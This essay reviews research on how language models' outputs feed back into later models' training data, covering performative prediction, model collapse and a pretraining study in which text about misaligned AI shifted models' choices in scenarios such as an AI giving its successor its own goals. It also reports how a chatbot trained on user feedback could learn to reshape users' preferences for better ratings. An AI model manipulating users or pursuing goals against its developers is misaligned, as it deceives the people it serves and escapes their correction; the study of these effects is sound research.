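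If people do pick up these habits, detectors such as Pangram will begin to flag people who write like a chatbot, and error rates measured on pages written before 2022 will no longer apply. Visokay and colleagues allow the error rates to drift after 2022, but measuring the drift directly requires recent pages that are certainly human.

There is better evidence on whether machine-written pages resemble one another more than other pages do. Dolezal and colleagues scored pairs of pages for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Pairs of machine-written or machine-assisted pages averaged 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other pages. Both numbers are small because most web pages are unrelated. Across 33 months, similarity tended to be higher in months with more machine text (a correlation of 0.47), though anything else that changed steadily over that period could have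 contributed. Machine text was also about twice as positive in tone.

Neither similarity of style nor page compressibility, a measure of how repetitive each page is, had a statistically significant link with the amount of machine text. Yet 83 per cent of the American adults surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. These results compare machine-written pages with other pages, or months with more machine text with months with less. They do not show that people who use chatbots begin to write more like one another when they write alone.

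### Text about AI in pretraining

Kulveit and Leventov both expect a later model to learn about itself from text. It could do so without recognising its own words, because people write a great deal about AI, including science fiction, news stories and technical papers on models that exploited flaws in their training rewards. A model trained on these texts and then told "You are an AI assistant" might predict that an AI assistant behaves like the AIs in them.

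Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four networks on data that differed only in what it said about AI. Each network had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first received ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, with repeated samples of the rest. The third and fourth received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose *misaligned* actions (contrary to what their developers intended) in the third network's documents and aligned actions in the fourth's.

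The researchers then asked each network to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to give it the developers' goals or its own. One set of questions came from articles, and the researchers had based the synthetic documents on the same scenarios. They kept a second set, from textbooks, out of the synthetic documents to see whether the effect generalised.

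| What the network read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A network that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The first and third networks chose it at close to that rate, so their scores could reflect random choice as much as a tendency towards bad behaviour. The filtered network, and especially the fourth, clearly favoured the aligned action. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions, so this experiment supports a self-fulfilling effect of good examples much better than one of bad examples.

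Fine-tuning weakened the differences without removing them. After identical fine-tuning, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one given aligned examples. The network trained on text about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may correct an undesirable behaviour more easily when the network has already been trained on examples of it. This is some reassurance for anyone worried that gloomy stories about AI will produce bad models, although the same team found that other ways of adding such text did lasting harm.

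The experiment's questions have only two possible answers and require no action. Tice and colleagues also used far less reinforcement learning after pretraining than developers of large commercial models do. Each network comes from a single training run, so the error bars show how much the results varied with the wording of the questions, but not how much they would vary between runs.

Even so, it shows that descriptions of AI systems in training text change how a new model behaves, which is one link the slow loop needs. The other link, from a deployed model's conduct to what people write about AI, is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the researchers wrote the documents themselves. If both links hold, a model's conduct could influence its successors even if none of its output appeared in their training data.

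### How much comes from a model's own predecessors

No one has published the share of a new model's training data that its predecessors wrote, but the measurements allow a rough calculation. It assumes, perhaps generously, that a leading company's models produced a third of all machine text on the web.

- If the company trained only on pages from August 2026 and removed nothing, its own earlier models would have written or edited about 8 per cent of the pages.
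- If it drew equally on every period since 2019, the share would be about 2 per cent.
- For a small developer whose models had produced one-twentieth of the machine text, the same pooled data would give 0.3 per cent.

The share of tokens would be lower still, since a page counts even if a model only edited it. The calculation also leaves out conversations and synthetic data.

These percentages measure only text the predecessor wrote. No detector can find the results of its suggestions, because what people write about them, such as the barometer owner's account of her dry day, looks like any other human page. A page that a chatbot wrote still carries a little information about the world, because someone chose to publish it. If a person asks for ten headlines and uses the fourth, only the fourth enters the next model's training data.

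Model output can make up a small share of training data overall but a large share on some subjects. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses repeated training in a simple model where each outcome mixes a stable part, which the deployed model cannot influence, with the deployed model's own prediction. The weight on the prediction can differ from one input to another. Suppose people use some phrase once per 10,000 words and the previous model uses it 11 times. If the previous model wrote 2 per cent of the text, the phrase will appear 1.2 times per 10,000 words in the next model's training data, which is close to human usage. But on a subject that few people write about, such as the settings of a new piece of software, the previous model might have written half the text, and the phrase will appear 6 times per 10,000 words.

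The experiment by Tice and colleagues also shows that a small share of the training data can be enough to have an effect. Their late documents made up less than a thousandth of all the training text. But the researchers wrote these documents to fit the test and placed them at the very end of training. An earlier model's output is rarely as relevant or as well timed unless the developer arranges it.

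Whether this signal counts as perception therefore depends less on its size than on whether the model can identify its source. People often perceive faint signals. Someone in a noisy crowd, for example, can pick out her own voice because her brain has a copy of the command to speak. A new model has no such copy for its predecessor's outputs, which arrive unlabelled, months later, among pages by people and other companies' models. The company may hold logs of what its earlier model wrote and could in principle match them with later pages, but then the company, rather than the model, would be recognising the outputs.

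Training text influences a model from outside, so Kulveit and colleagues can fairly call learning from it perception in the undemanding sense that active inference uses. Perceiving the effects of one's own actions requires more, and at present a later model mostly learns what chatbots in general write and what people say about them. This can still affect its behaviour, because a model instructed that it is an AI assistant can apply descriptions of AI assistants to itself, even if they were written about another company's model.

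## What repeated retraining does to the model and the world

If each generation of models changes the text that the next one learns from, the effects could build up over many rounds or fade away. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for such questions called *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes the thing predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the customer more interest, which can then cause the default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, in which saying "I promise" is an act rather than a description.

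Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true even though people react to it.

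### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues applied this idea to models that developers retrain. Write D(θ) for the data that appear once developers deploy a model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D) for that model's average loss on the data D. A model can then be good in two senses:

- *performatively stable*: θ has the lowest Risk(θ′, D(θ)) of all models θ′
- *performatively optimal*: θ has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ

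A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted. Developers can check for stability with data from one deployment, but to check for optimality they would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since no other model fits the data it produces better.

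Suppose a website publishes the probability, h, that a shop will sell out of a toy by the weekend. Shoppers who see a high number hurry to buy, so the toy sells out with probability 0.2 + 0.6h. The site periodically retrains on the latest records, using the same loss as a language model. If the toy sold out in 74 per cent of recent weeks, the forecast with the lowest loss on those records is 0.74, so the site publishes that next.

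| Published forecast | How often the toy then sells out | Loss on the records used for training | Loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | | 0.677 |
| 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.573 | 0.673 |
| 0.644 | 0.586 | 0.651 | 0.685 |
| 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 (where retraining ends) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.84 (lowest loss) | 0.704 | | 0.665 |

Retraining brings the forecast to 0.5, which is performatively stable but is also where the toy's sales are hardest to predict. The loss after publication is lowest near 0.84 and, by symmetry, near 0.16, but neither forecast is stable. If a site published 0.84, the toy would sell out 70 per cent of the time, and retraining would lower the forecast to 0.70. The optimal forecast is exaggerated because exaggeration makes shoppers more predictable, which more than compensates for the error.

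Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's loss after deployment into a part due to *learning*, which fits existing data, and a part due to *steering*, which changes the data so that a lower loss becomes possible. Suppose the site publishes 0.5 and somebody proposes 0.84. On the existing records, in which the toy sold out half the time, 0.84 has a loss of 1.003, compared with 0.693 for 0.5. Publishing 0.84 would raise the sell-out rate and so reduce its loss by 0.338, to 0.665. Retraining compares forecasts only on existing records, so it never selects 0.84. In active inference, learning corresponds to revising beliefs and steering to acting on the world. Retraining selects models only for learning, even when each model it produces changes the world.

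Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. The toy shop is a mild case under this loss but an extreme one under squared error, the average of (h − y)², where y is 1 if the toy sells out and 0 if it doesn't. Under squared error, the stable forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, compared with 0.20 for forecasts of 0 and 1.

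Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that this can happen quite generally. He proves that a forecaster can always find *calibrated* predictions, whatever people do in response, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. But such predictions can have the highest possible loss after deployment and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone auditing the website at 0.5 would find nothing wrong, because it predicts a sell-out half the time and the toy sells out half the time.

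Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that it converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For the toy shop under squared error, the slope of the shoppers' response has to be below 1, and it is 0.6. The theorem also requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, with a single minimum. Neural network losses don't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to language models.

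### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The toy forecast is partly self-fulfilling, but some forecasts are self-defeating. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear after a concert, drivers take it and cause a jam. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic as an illustration, as do Kehrenberg and colleagues, but neither paper gives measurements of real roads.

Suppose the app publishes a probability h that the side road will jam, and the road then jams with probability 0.9 − 0.8h. Starting from 0.1, retraining gives 0.82, then 0.24, 0.70 and 0.34. The forecasts alternate above and below 0.5, getting closer each time. The early forecasts are badly wrong because drivers act on them.

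With a more abrupt response, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If every driver takes the side road when the forecast is below 0.5 and nobody takes it otherwise, a forecast of 0.4 guarantees a jam and a forecast of 0.6 guarantees a clear road, so no single forecast can come true. The argument from 1954 fails here because the curve has a break in it. Perdomo's solution lets the forecaster choose among several forecasts at random. If the app announces 0.49 on half of all days and 0.51 on the others, the road jams on half the days, about as often as forecast. An audit that treated 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly the same would pass the app, but anyone who knew the drivers' rule could tell from the forecast each morning whether the road would jam.

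Acting on a medical prediction can make it come true or keep it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient may die as a result, and the model will seem to have been right. Hospitals also use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. If a high score prompts extra care and the patient stays well, the model will seem to have been wrong.

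Self-defeating forecasts don't always make the world less predictable, as the readmission model shows. Suppose 30 per cent of a group of patients would return without extra care, and 10 per cent with it. The care makes the outcome easier to predict, lowering the best forecast's loss from 0.61 to 0.33. But a model retrained on the new records learns that these patients rarely return and gives them low scores. If the hospital then stops the extra care, 30 per cent return again. To avoid this cycle, the hospital could record who received the care and train the model to predict readmission with and without it.

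A chatbot that recommends a quiet beach to thousands of people is in the same position as the navigation app, because its recommendation can make the beach crowded. If writers drop a phrase because it has come to sound like a chatbot, that response is also self-defeating, and it would make a later model's training text less like the earlier model's output. Anyone arguing that the slow loop makes the world more predictable therefore has to show that the self-fulfilling responses outweigh the others.

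### What retraining converges to

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt asks what happens when a model's influence is strong, which the 2020 theorem doesn't cover. He calls the part of the outcome that the model cannot influence the *stable signal*. His main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the most promising ones prominently, so that people watch them for longer. With squared error, each round of retraining gives

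f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ)

Here f(t) is the current prediction, f* is the stable signal (in this case, the quality of the video), α is the weight of quality in the outcome, and β is the weight of the platform's own prediction. The developer chooses δ, a penalty on large predictions. The predictions stop changing when they reach

α f* / (1 + δ − β)

and they reach this point from any start exactly when β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by β/(1 + δ).

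Suppose a good video would get 3 more minutes of viewing than the average video on its merits (α = 1, f* = 3). If β is 0.5 and there is no penalty, retraining raises the predicted advantage from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 minutes, and eventually to 6, so the platform doubles the video's advantage. The model's typical error may stay the same size, since individual viewers' tastes vary as much as before, but videos now differ more from one another and the model explains a larger share of those differences. In this limited sense, retraining makes viewing more predictable.

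If β is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 3, they settle at 1.2 minutes above average, while people watch the video for 4.8 minutes more than average. The model still ranks good videos above bad ones but gets the amounts badly wrong. Hardt accepts this and concludes that retraining recovers the ranking implied by the stable signal, but not the signal's absolute size. Without the penalty, there is also a perverse equilibrium at −6. If the platform predicts that people will watch the good video for 6 minutes less than average, it ranks the video low, and the prediction comes true. Retraining moves away from this point unless the platform starts exactly there.

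Hardt proves a stronger result for services that only need a ranking. If the developer rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, the rankings converge to the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, though stronger feedback slows convergence. If 90 per cent of a click comes from the platform's own ranking and 10 per cent from quality, his bound on the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round, so it falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 22 rounds. That takes less than a month with daily retraining and about 22 years with yearly retraining. The result doesn't cover self-defeating predictions, for which β is negative.

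Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback, provided nothing else in the environment changes. The website's first three forecasts were 0.9, 0.74 and 0.644, so the changes were −0.16 and −0.096. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.6, the weight of the forecast in the shoppers' response. The site can then calculate that retraining will end at 0.5 and publish that forecast immediately. It could also use the same information to find 0.84, though Hardt's method is for reaching the stable point.

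His section on language models contains theorems and no experiments. A model that minimises the loss perfectly reproduces the probabilities in its training text. If a share λ of the new text comes from the current model and the rest has the probabilities P* of high-quality human text, the next model is

P(t+1) = (1 − λ) P* + λ P(t)

Each round multiplies the difference between the model and human text by λ. If a third of the training text comes from the previous model, less than 4 per cent of an initial error is left after three generations. The toy shop follows the same equation, with λ = 0.6. Its P* is 0.5 because the shoppers' own behaviour, apart from the forecast, was an even split, so retraining ended at the least predictable outcome. If P* had been 0.95, retraining would have ended there, with a loss of 0.199.

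The initial error can still disappear if the share of fresh human text shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error eventually disappears. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. With no fresh text, the model doesn't change, because its own output already matches its predictions.

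Developers usually keep old data and add to it. Hardt shows that the model's new output then has no effect on average, because it has the same probabilities as the collection the model learned from. Only fresh text changes the model, and each round's fresh text makes up a shrinking share of the collection. If each round adds equal amounts of fresh and generated text, cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds. Keeping everything is therefore safe under these assumptions, but the first model's mistakes last much longer.

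These results assume an idealised case in which the model fits an unlimited amount of text perfectly, the software samples output with exactly the probabilities the model gives, and the model does not influence what people write.

### When a model's output exaggerates its predictions

When picking tokens, software often favours the more probable ones, to a degree set by the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1, which widens the gap between probable and improbable tokens.

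Suppose 60 per cent of writers say "sofa" and 40 per cent say "couch", and a model learns these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes "sofa" 69 per cent of the time. If the next model trains only on this output, it learns 0.69 and writes "sofa" 84 per cent of the time. The model after that learns 0.84 and writes "sofa" 96 per cent of the time. Within a few more generations, the models almost never write "couch".

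Repeated retraining makes the training text more predictable but makes the model worse at predicting what people write. The model that has learned a probability of 0.96 has a loss of 0.16 on its own training text. On text by people, who still use "couch" 40 per cent of the time, its loss is 1.34, twice the 0.67 of a model with the true proportions.

Fresh human text stops this process before it reaches the extreme. When 90 per cent of the training text is fresh, the model's probability for "sofa" settles near 0.611, slightly above the human probability of 0.6.

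| Share of training text from the previous model | Where the probability of "sofa" settles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.611 |
| 33% | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 |

In this example, accumulating data slows the rise in probability but does not stop it. Suppose developers keep the original human text and add an equal amount of the latest model's output every round, with no fresh human text. The probability rises to 0.65, 0.69 and 0.72 in the first three rounds, compared with 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 when they replace the data each time, and it keeps rising slowly towards 1. Hardt's proof that accumulated output does no harm assumes that the output matches the model's probabilities, which is not true at a low temperature.

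### Model collapse and the replies to it

Researchers have looked for such effects in real networks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines *model collapse* as a decline in the performance of generative models as developers train later generations on more and more synthetic data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes a typical experiment. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on human text, then have it continue the opening of each passage. They fine-tune the next generation on the human openings and machine continuations, and repeat the cycle a fixed number of times. In some runs the model trains entirely on this output, and in others only partly.

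The best-known results come from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who tested models ranging from a simple statistical mixture to the language model OPT. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises their findings as two stages. In early collapse, errors accumulate and the model drifts from the true distribution. In late collapse, rare events disappear permanently.

Rare events can disappear by chance, even without a low temperature. A word with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 37 per cent of thousand-word samples. A model that fits such a sample exactly gives the word a probability of zero, so neither it nor any model that learns only from its output can produce the word again. Hardt's equations don't capture this because they assume an unlimited sample. With realistic amounts of training text, the words and facts at risk are much rarer, but there are a great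 many of them.

Guo and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), also found that training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings over successive generations. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* describes a related test in which language models generated logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The share of synthetic data in training was the main predictor of collapse.

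Almost everyone accepts that a model degrades if developers repeatedly train it only on its own output, but researchers disagree about what happens when they mix in other data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reports work on image models that compared fully synthetic training with loops that added human data or kept the old data. Only loops with enough human data avoided collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that most experiments are unrealistic because they replace old data instead of adding to it. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and both human and machine text were presumably accumulating in these datasets. When the researchers let data accumulate this way, the transformers (the type of network behind language models) they trained on text avoided collapse. They then used a sequence of simple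 linear models to explain why accumulating and replacing data have different effects.

On the other side, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replied that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

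Part of this dispute is probably about what "collapse" means. A model whose probability of "sofa" settles at 0.611 has not collapsed if the word means that errors grow without limit, but it has collapsed slightly if the word means that synthetic data leave a model permanently worse than human data alone would have. The evidence favours the view that enough human text prevents errors from growing without limit over a sequence of models. A small lasting error may still matter to developers who want the best possible model.

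Developers can also change how a model learns from suspect text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, on the grounds that these are more likely to be artefacts of machine writing. The resulting models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. In the "sofa" example, it would remove some of the training cases that push the model's most confident predictions even higher. Removing machine-written text with a detector would interrupt the loop more directly, but its success would depend on the detector's accuracy.

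### When people change as well

In these experiments, the human text stays the same while the models change. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts this closed technical loop with an open social one, in which a community's language changes as people adopt what models write. People or institutions decide which machine-written phrases and ideas survive, and the social loop can have consequences even if nobody retrains a model.

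If this happens on a large scale, P* in Hardt's equation is no longer independent of the model. Suppose a third of the training text comes from the previous model, and the people who wrote the rest have moved a fifth of the way from their own habits towards the model's. The model's effective weight is then about 47 per cent, not 33, so measured shares of machine-written text would understate the feedback. Hardt's theory still applies as long as some part of what people write remains independent of the model. Retraining would still converge to that part, but more slowly.

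People could also amplify what they take from a model. In the toy shop, shoppers might overreact to confident forecasts, treating 0.6 as if it were 0.69 and 0.9 as if it were 0.99, which is the same exaggeration as a temperature of 0.5. The response is still 0.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast, but the forecast is now the exaggerated one. Starting from 0.9, retraining ends near 0.72 instead of 0.5, with a loss of 0.589 instead of 0.693. Starting from 0.1, it ends near 0.28, with the same loss. A forecast of exactly 0.5 would still be self-fulfilling, but 0.51 leads to 0.512, then to 0.514, and continues to rise towards 0.72.

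Retraining alone has made sales more predictable here. The site has no goal of doing so and only fits the latest records at each step. This also illustrates the instability that Kulveit suspected in pure predictors, in which small departures grow by themselves. With two equally common alternatives, it occurs when the weight of the feedback (0.6 in this example) is greater than the temperature (0.5).

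But the weight of the feedback limits the effect. If a share λ of the next outcome follows the model and the rest is an even split, the frequency of the more common alternative can rise only to 0.5 + λ/2, even if the model always outputs it. If a company's earlier models wrote 8 per cent of its new training text, a generous estimate, the limit is 0.54, and the instability would appear only at temperatures below 0.08. On a narrow subject where the earlier model wrote half the text, the limit is 0.75 and the temperature threshold is 0.5, so large shifts become much more plausible.

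Retraining therefore pushes an evenly balanced question towards one answer mainly when people or software exaggerate the model's output. If they pass on its probabilities without exaggeration, retraining recovers whatever regularity existed independently of the model. Outcomes may then become easier or harder to predict, depending on how far the first model had pushed them from that regularity. Self-defeating responses pull outcomes away from a confident forecast, although an intervention like the hospital's can still make an event rarer and so more predictable.

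The two cases also differ in that the training text becomes more predictable in the "sofa" case, whereas people's behavior does in the toy shop. A model can influence the training text just by producing a lot of text, but it can influence people's behavior only if they act on its output.

None of these cases selects a model because the world became more predictable after its release. The toy forecast of 0.84 has a lower loss than 0.5, but retraining discards it because it fits the existing records badly. Selecting it would require comparing what happened after the site published 0.5 with what happened after it published 0.84. Pretraining doesn't make that comparison, because it scores every version of a network on text that already exists. A developer could make it by releasing two models and keeping the one with the lower loss on later data.

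## Whether training can reward changing the world

Kulveit expects training to favour models that change the world, even if the model has no goal and its developers have no plan for it to do so.

### An explanation that spreads

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit writes that with a tighter feedback loop, training "can also pick calculations which lead to loss minimization channelled through the world". He imagines a computation inside GPT that produces a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT, and it gets into papers and blogs. If the next model has the same computation, or learns it during training, the computation helps to predict those papers and blogs, so training strengthens it. This requires no reinforcement learning.

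Suppose that nine writers in ten explain the formula with algebra and one in ten with a picture. Every writer then starts asking the latest model first, and it gives each explanation as often as it appeared in the training text. Writers who are shown the picture repeat it 90 per cent of the time because it is memorable, while those who are shown the algebra repeat it half the time. Writers who don't repeat the model's explanation write what they would have written anyway. If developers retrain on each round of new text, the picture's share rises from 10 per cent to 14, 17 and 19 per cent over the first three rounds, and eventually levels off at about 36 per cent.

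The picture spreads as Kulveit describes, but this makes the text harder to predict. One explanation used to dominate and now both are common, so the lowest possible loss on the choice between them has risen from 0.33 to 0.65. If people had found the algebra more memorable, the picture's share would have fallen to 2 per cent and the loss to 0.10. Retraining spreads the explanation that people repeat, whether that raises or lowers the loss.

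Kulveit and colleagues predict that minimising prediction error alone will give models a drive to modify the world. They are claiming that training rewards a model for making the world easier to predict. This is a much bolder claim than saying that later models will produce more of the outputs people copy, which almost any feedback will make true. Whether training could produce such a drive depends on how it assigns credit.

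### What the gradient counts

Training adjusts a network's weights using the *gradient*, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. A forum post from July 2023, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, argues that pretraining on human text is *consequence-blind*, because the text already exists and does not depend on the model's outputs. Such pretraining rewards a prediction for matching the text, not for any effect it might have on a reader.

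Consequence-blind training can still produce a network that looks ahead. To predict a chess player's next move, a network may have to work out how the opponent would reply. Networks also prepare for later tokens. When a network processes "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training encourages this because the computation at later positions can use internal activity from earlier ones, so the gradient from a later prediction also adjusts the earlier computation. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) makes the same point. The forum post describes informal experiments that blocked this path in four networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared them with four ordinary ones. Blocking it reduced performance a little in the smallest network and more in the larger ones, though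 the post gives no figures.

But preparing for the next word is different from changing it, as a comment below the post explains with a small model. In a version with words, half of a set of texts continue with "amen" and then end. The other half continue with "meanwhile", followed by any of 100 equally probable words. A network that gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word and 2.30 on whatever follows. A network that gave "amen" 0.9 would write more predictable text when generating on its own. But training supplies the actual word whatever the network predicted, so the average loss on what follows stays at 2.30, while the loss on the present word rises to 1.20. The gradient therefore pushes the probability of "amen" back to 0.5.

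The post acknowledges that consequence-blindness partially breaks down when the training text includes language model output, and says the effect on training is unclear. In the toy shop, the data depend on the model, so raising the forecast changes the loss after publication through both learning and steering.

At a forecast of 0.7, the toy sells out 62 per cent of the time. The effect on loss through learning is +0.38 per unit of forecast, because 0.7 is already above the sell-out rate in the records. The effect through steering is −0.51, because a higher forecast makes shoppers easier to predict. The total is −0.13, so a site minimising its loss after publication would raise its forecast. Retraining uses only the effect through learning, so it lowers the forecast.

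The records depend on the site's earlier forecasts, but the gradient has no term for that dependence because the records are fixed before training begins. The same is true of a language model trained on pages an earlier model wrote. The objection therefore holds against the bolder claim even when earlier outputs shape the training data, as long as the model is trained only by ordinary gradient training on a fixed dataset. It does not rule out the spread of a memorable explanation, which only requires that the text change and the next model fit it.

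### Where credit can enter

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could learn to choose predictions for their effects on the world, even if no gradient passed through those effects in training. The model might search among candidate predictions and compare the scores it expects for each. Outside selection might favour such a model, through economic competition or an algorithm that trains many models and copies the best. A model that learned only from historical records might generalise badly once it knows its predictions have influence. Or developers might one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

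If the company published the toy forecast of 0.84 in one town and a forecast of 0.5 in another, and after a year kept the version with the lower loss, this selection from outside would favour 0.84. Nobody would have to calculate how shoppers respond, because their response would already affect the losses being compared.

Developers compare released language models on benchmarks, user ratings and revenue, not on how well each predicts next year's web. This selection favours effects on people that raise those numbers, and a more predictable web isn't obviously one of them. The signal is also weak, because picking the best of eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information, whereas a pretraining run adjusts billions of weights over trillions of tokens. A few such choices a year could shift a broad tendency, such as how readily a chatbot flatters people, but they could hardly produce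 a detailed strategy for steering what people write.

Training on user feedback rewards more of an output's effects. When the reward depends on a whole answer, training adjusts the early tokens according to how the answer ended, so the model's outputs get credit for their effect on its later outputs. When the reward depends on a long conversation, they also get credit for their effects on the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system which learns from human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a chatbot might get better ratings if its users learned to ask only easy questions. Training would reward the chatbot for teaching them to do this if the developer scored each answer by the average rating over the following month, but not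 if the developer scored each answer by its own rating alone.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies that run their models on problems with checkable answers and add the answers or reasoning from successful attempts to training data. Later models can pick up an earlier model's behaviour this way without anyone intending it. If the earlier model solved its problems in an odd, clipped style, later models can learn that style too. But this process rewards solving the problem and gives a model no credit for making the world easier to predict.

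### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published the best-known experiments on this question in September 2020. They coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had, and *revealed* otherwise. In the toy shop, the incentive to publish 0.84 is present, but retraining hides it.

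They wanted to know whether changing the training algorithm, but not the loss, could reveal such an incentive. The change they studied most was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the parameters themselves, it can select directly for parameters that have changed the data in a useful way.

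In the simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so the intended prediction is zero for both. But if its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number loses all its variance and is exactly zero at the next step. If both variances are 1, a learner that predicts zero for both has an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25. The error falls one step later, in data that ordinary training treats as given.

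The other small test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour. Cooperating shows that the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future circumstances.

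Under ordinary training, learners almost never acted on either incentive. With population-based training, they often predicted more than 0.5 or cooperated, particularly when populations were large and copying was frequent. A remedy called *context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next one. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except that with ten learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

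Cooperation is puzzling when copying happens at every step, because an algorithm that uses only the latest reward should favour defectors. In the paper's example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and the algorithm copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original now faces its own earlier defection and earns −0.5. The algorithm therefore overwrites the original with the copy, which also defects, so the number of defectors does not increase.

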